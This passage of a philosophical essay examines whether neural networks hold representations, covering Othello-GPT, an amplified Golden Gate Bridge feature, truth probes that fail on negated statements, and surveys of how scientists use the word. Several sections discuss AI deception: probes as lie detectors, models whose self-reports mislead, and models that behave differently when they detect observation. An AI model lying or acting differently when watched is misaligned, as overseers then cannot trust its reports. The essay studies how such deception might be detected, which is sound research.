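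The argument's main weakness is that a system can work without a look-up table and still have no representations. The edge network computes its outputs instead of looking them up, but Ramsey would still call its hidden units relays. The causal mediators Krakauer and Ramsey describe are another serious contender, although Yetman says there are no others. A thermostat's strip also seems to meet all four conditions, including robustness, since it helps keep the room warm whether it is windy or still outside. Yetman would have to accept that thermostats have representations or add a condition that excludes them.

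The colour experiment is harder for Ramsey to dismiss. To name colours under the changed scheme, the model apparently had to use the relations between colours, and Ramsey accepts that using shared structure in this way can be representation. But the evidence is only behavioural, and Yetman warns against relying on behaviour alone. In one example, Maha usually drives home by a memorised route but one day has to collect her children on the way. If she succeeds, she may have used a mental map, but she may also have tried every road or followed a rule such as "take every second right turn". We would have to look inside her head to find out which she did.

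Yetman thinks some findings about Othello-GPT's internals would be impossible to explain without representations. For example, late in a game, the model often computes its move before it computes the board, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then, so it doesn't need the board. We could restate this finding in terms of which directions become predictive in which layers, so "impossible" is too strong. But it is hard to see why anyone would have compared those layers without thinking of the directions as representing the board.

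The rewritten claims can also predict behaviour in new cases if we make them more general. Instead of listing the effects of the bridge feature one by one, we could say that amplifying it has the same effects as mentioning the bridge. This predicts how the model will answer questions nobody has tried, without attributing content to the feature. But it is clearly false, because the amplified model named the bridge as a food, and mentioning a bridge doesn't normally make a model do that. The claim that the feature represents the bridge doesn't predict that answer either.

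### Comparing different models

Two models can both represent the Golden Gate Bridge even if one uses a single neuron and the other uses a direction across thousands. Their activations have nothing obvious in common, so a version of this claim without the word "represent" has to compare what the states do. We can say that each model has a state that responds to the bridge and makes the model more likely to write about it. This works well when the models do similar things, but it is less clear what to compare when one writes text and the other only classifies photographs.

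Another substitute is to compare the geometry of the activations. In kernel alignment, a method Landau and Keren explain, researchers measure how similar one model's activations are for every pair of inputs, do the same for another model, and check whether the two sets of similarities match. The models don't need to have the same number of neurons or even take the same kind of input. Huh and colleagues found that larger and better models match more closely, which, according to their "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", is because the models are all approaching the structure of one underlying reality.

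Landau and Keren object that we can't infer what the states are about from matching similarities. Suppose two models both treat a photograph of a husky as more like one of a wolf than one of a poodle. They may both be responding to the shape of the animals, or to the snow behind the husky and the wolf. Larger models also offer more opportunities for chance correlations, as Gröger and colleagues showed, and many of the reported matches disappeared when they corrected for this. The remaining matches are more modest but still give some evidence of how models organise their inputs, and "alignment of activations" describes them without implying that the models agree about the world.

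### What a truth probe detects

The claim that a model knows a statement to be false matters to people who hope to build lie detectors for AI. Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that truth probes generalise poorly shows how much can depend on the wording. They trained probes on the activations of an early language model, LLaMA 30B, using six sets of true and false statements. Yetman reports that the probes classified between 72.2% and 97.3% of statements correctly. But when Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on negated versions of the statements, the probes' accuracy fell sharply, and some did worse than chance.

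*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a later finding that may explain such failures. Bürger and colleagues found two directions related to truth. One tracks truth in general, while the other also depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

A simplified example shows how this can lead to scores below chance. Suppose the hidden state for a statement consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 2 if the statement would be true without the word "not", and −2 if it would be false. For affirmative statements, the two numbers always have the same sign. A simple probe trained only on affirmative statements might therefore add the first number to twice the second and answer "true" if the total is positive.

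| Statement | Hidden state | Total | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | (1, 2) | 5 | True |
| Paris is in Italy. | (−1, −2) | −5 | False |
| Paris is not in Italy. | (1, −2) | −3 | False |
| Paris is not in France. | (−1, 2) | 3 | True |

The probe is always right about affirmative statements and always wrong about negated ones. A probe that used only the first number would be right about all four. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed even when their training included some other negated statements, so either their model had no such general direction or the training data wasn't enough to find it.

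The test on negations refutes the claim that the model represents truth and the probe has found where, because a state that represents truth should also work for "Paris is not in Italy". It doesn't refute the narrower claim that the probe's score correlates with truth on these six sets of statements. The representational claim covers more cases and so could be wrong in more ways, which makes it useful to test but dangerous to rely on untested. Yetman defends probes by pointing out that not all correlations are spurious. Cells in the visual cortex respond most directly to patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain uses their activity as information about objects. But in the example above, the correlation reverses when the statements contain "not", so a lie detector built on it would label the model's statement a lie when it said that Paris was not in Italy.

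Representational language also lets us distinguish the model's errors from the probe's. When the probe labels "Paris is not in Italy" as false, the model may represent the statement incorrectly, or the probe may decode the representation incorrectly. In the first case we should improve the model, and in the second the probe. Without representational language, we can say only that the probe's label differs from the correct one. To choose between the two explanations, we would need more evidence than the probe provides. We could ask the model where Paris is and check which internal states its answer depends on.

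Later results are more encouraging. Friedman and Duede report that Bürger and colleagues' general direction works for new topics. But they also point out that a probe trained to detect truth may instead detect something that usually accompanies it, such as wide acceptance among experts. A detector with this fault would classify a model's sincere disagreement with experts as lying.

### Belief needs behavioural evidence

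Researchers in propositional interpretability try to work out what a model believes, wants or intends, often by looking for internal states that play the right roles. Even a perfect detector of truth would not detect beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should generally be accurate, cohere with the model's other such states, work the same way across topics, and guide what the model does.

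Friedman and Duede object that a state can meet these conditions without being a belief. During a trial, a defence lawyer may reason and act on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this attitude acceptance. Beliefs respond to evidence and normally stay the same from one context to another, whereas acceptance depends on what someone is trying to do. To tell them apart, we have to see what happens when the evidence or the practical stakes change. Friedman and Duede suggest varying a model's instructions, the kind of request, the available tools and how much of the earlier conversation is included in the model's input.

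They support this with a case from neuroscience. Some fish produce electric fields that help them find objects in the dark. Researchers had studied how these fish responded to electrical signals that covered the whole body. The researchers did not realise that prey produce much more localised signals until they watched the fish hunt. When they applied such signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

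The case shows that observing behaviour can tell researchers what to look for inside a system, but not that it can replace internal evidence. Friedman and Duede suggest that researchers can answer many questions about language models by observing what the models do, without settling whether the models have mental states. But they acknowledge that models' reports about their own work are often misleading, and that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being observed. A researcher could run a truth probe in every context that Friedman and Duede list. If the model's answer changed with the stakes while the internal state stayed the same, that would be much better evidence of deception than the changed answer alone.

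We can therefore describe much of what we mean by belief in causal terms, though it takes more words. We can say that a state changes with the evidence, stays the same when the stakes change, and guides answers on many topics. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Nicholas Shea argues that an agent's representations must also be in some sense coherent, and that the agent needs a mechanism to keep them coherent. A single probe can't show that a network meets these requirements.

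Claims about deception are harder to restate in purely causal terms. To deceive someone about the location of Paris, a model has to give one answer while an internal state represents another, and only things with contents can conflict in this way. A causal account can replace the conflict with an unusual combination, such as a state that normally accompanies the answer "false" occurring with the answer "true". This would help catch a model that lies occasionally. But if a model lied all the time, the combination would not be unusual, and we could call its answers lies only if we had some other reason to think that the state meant "false".

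### A different concept in AI?

The loose use of "representation" in machine learning may involve a different concept from the philosophers', not just a lower standard. Sprevak and Fallon report an argument by Nina Poth and Annika Schuster that the concept used in AI differs fundamentally from those used in cognitive science and scientific modelling with respect to content, use and the ability to misrepresent. If Poth and Schuster are right, an engineer who calls a layer's activations "the representation of an image" need not be making a claim that Ramsey would dispute, since in the engineer's sense the activations represent that image however badly the model classifies it.

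This could protect the claim about the Golden Gate Bridge, if that claim means only that the model encodes the bridge in a usable form. It helps less with the other two claims. A lie detector is useful only if its output is about what the model takes to be true, and the developers of the careless agent want to know whether it was wrong about its situation. Researchers who make such claims are using the philosophers' concept, or something close to it, even if they learned the word from engineers.

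### Should researchers change how they use the word?

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) tested how researchers apply the concept of representation. They sent over 14,000 emails and advertised the survey online, and 736 people completed it. They analysed the answers of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. Participants read about experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures, often of faces. They rated, on a seven-point scale, whether they would say the brain activity represented the pictures, was about them, identified them, carried information about them, responded to them or processed them.

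There were four studies:

- **Scale.** Some participants read about a single neuron and others about a whole brain area. This made very little difference to their answers.
- **Specificity.** The area responded either only to faces or to both faces and houses. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when it responded only to faces, but among neuroscientists the difference was too small to be significant.
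- **Function.** Some participants learned that the area belonged to a larger network involved in recognising faces. Favela and Machery found no evidence that this made them more willing to say "represents".
- **Error.** An area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it had misrepresented the house, and philosophers were less unwilling.

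A large majority in each group said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists had to say whether a particular brain response represented a picture, their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree". They were much more willing to say that the brain responded to the picture or processed it. Their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposing camps. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept is imprecise, and that researchers may not distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke, which indicates fire but can't misrepresent it.

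A middle answer could also be a sensible response to too little information. Most of the descriptions reported only a correlation, which Ramsey would also consider insufficient. This explains the third study less well, because its participants learned something about how the brain used the activity and still hesitated. Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the survey, questions its assumption about what the concept is for. Even if "representation" doesn't sort brain activity neatly into two kinds, it may still have a legitimate role in research. That is a fair point against abolishing the word, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know a particular paper's findings.

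The survey paper left open whether scientists should reform the concept of representation or eliminate it. Favela and Machery later gave more weight to a third option, understanding why such a loose concept is useful. In Middlebrooks (2025), *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, a recorded discussion, Favela compares "representation" with "gene", whose loose meaning helps molecular and behavioural biologists talk to each other. Machery doubts that reform would work, because the meanings of words drift and scientists tend to ignore or change the definitions philosophers propose. Favela says he would still prefer to get rid of the word.

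In the same discussion, Krakauer objects that loose use of the word "representation" makes it look as if neuroscientists have explained something when they haven't. He has no doubt that people have mental representations, and says that anyone who spent a week on a neurology ward would agree, because patients can lose them. But he says neuroscientists also use the word for any neural activity that carries information about a stimulus. They rarely say that the nerve endings behind the stretch reflex "represent" a muscle's position, but they do say "represent" when they find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions. This makes it sound as if they have begun to explain thought. Machery replies that this claim about usage could be tested by analysing published papers. Rosa Cao would let neuroscientists keep the word as long as nobody confuses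 the two meanings, but she worries that philosophers already cite neuroscience as proof of the richer kind of representation.

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, defend the ambiguity as a normal part of unfinished science. They argue that the concept's purpose is to help explain how nervous systems produce abilities such as perception and memory. For example, pressing on a closed eye can make someone see flashes, because cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists say that the cells represent light and not pressure, because they are trying to explain vision, and only the response to light is part of it. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa add that nobody yet knows what form such explanations will take, so a strict definition now might exclude states that turn out to matter. They do reject talk of representation that serves only to advance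 someone's career.

A reader of their summary replied that meaning doesn't belong in a causal science at all, so imprecision isn't the problem. In this reader's view, no number of recordings could show what a neuron's activity means. This assumes that theories such as Dretske's must fail. It is harder to answer the reader's other question, which is how scientists will recognise the explanation they are looking for if they don't know what kind it is.

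Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's defence suits a field that is still deciding what to look for. Interpretability is such a field, since its researchers disagree about whether to study neurons or directions. The defence is less convincing once someone wants to rely on a result. A researcher who claims that a model "represents falsehood" can say, without defining representation, whether the probe still works on statements that contain the word "not".
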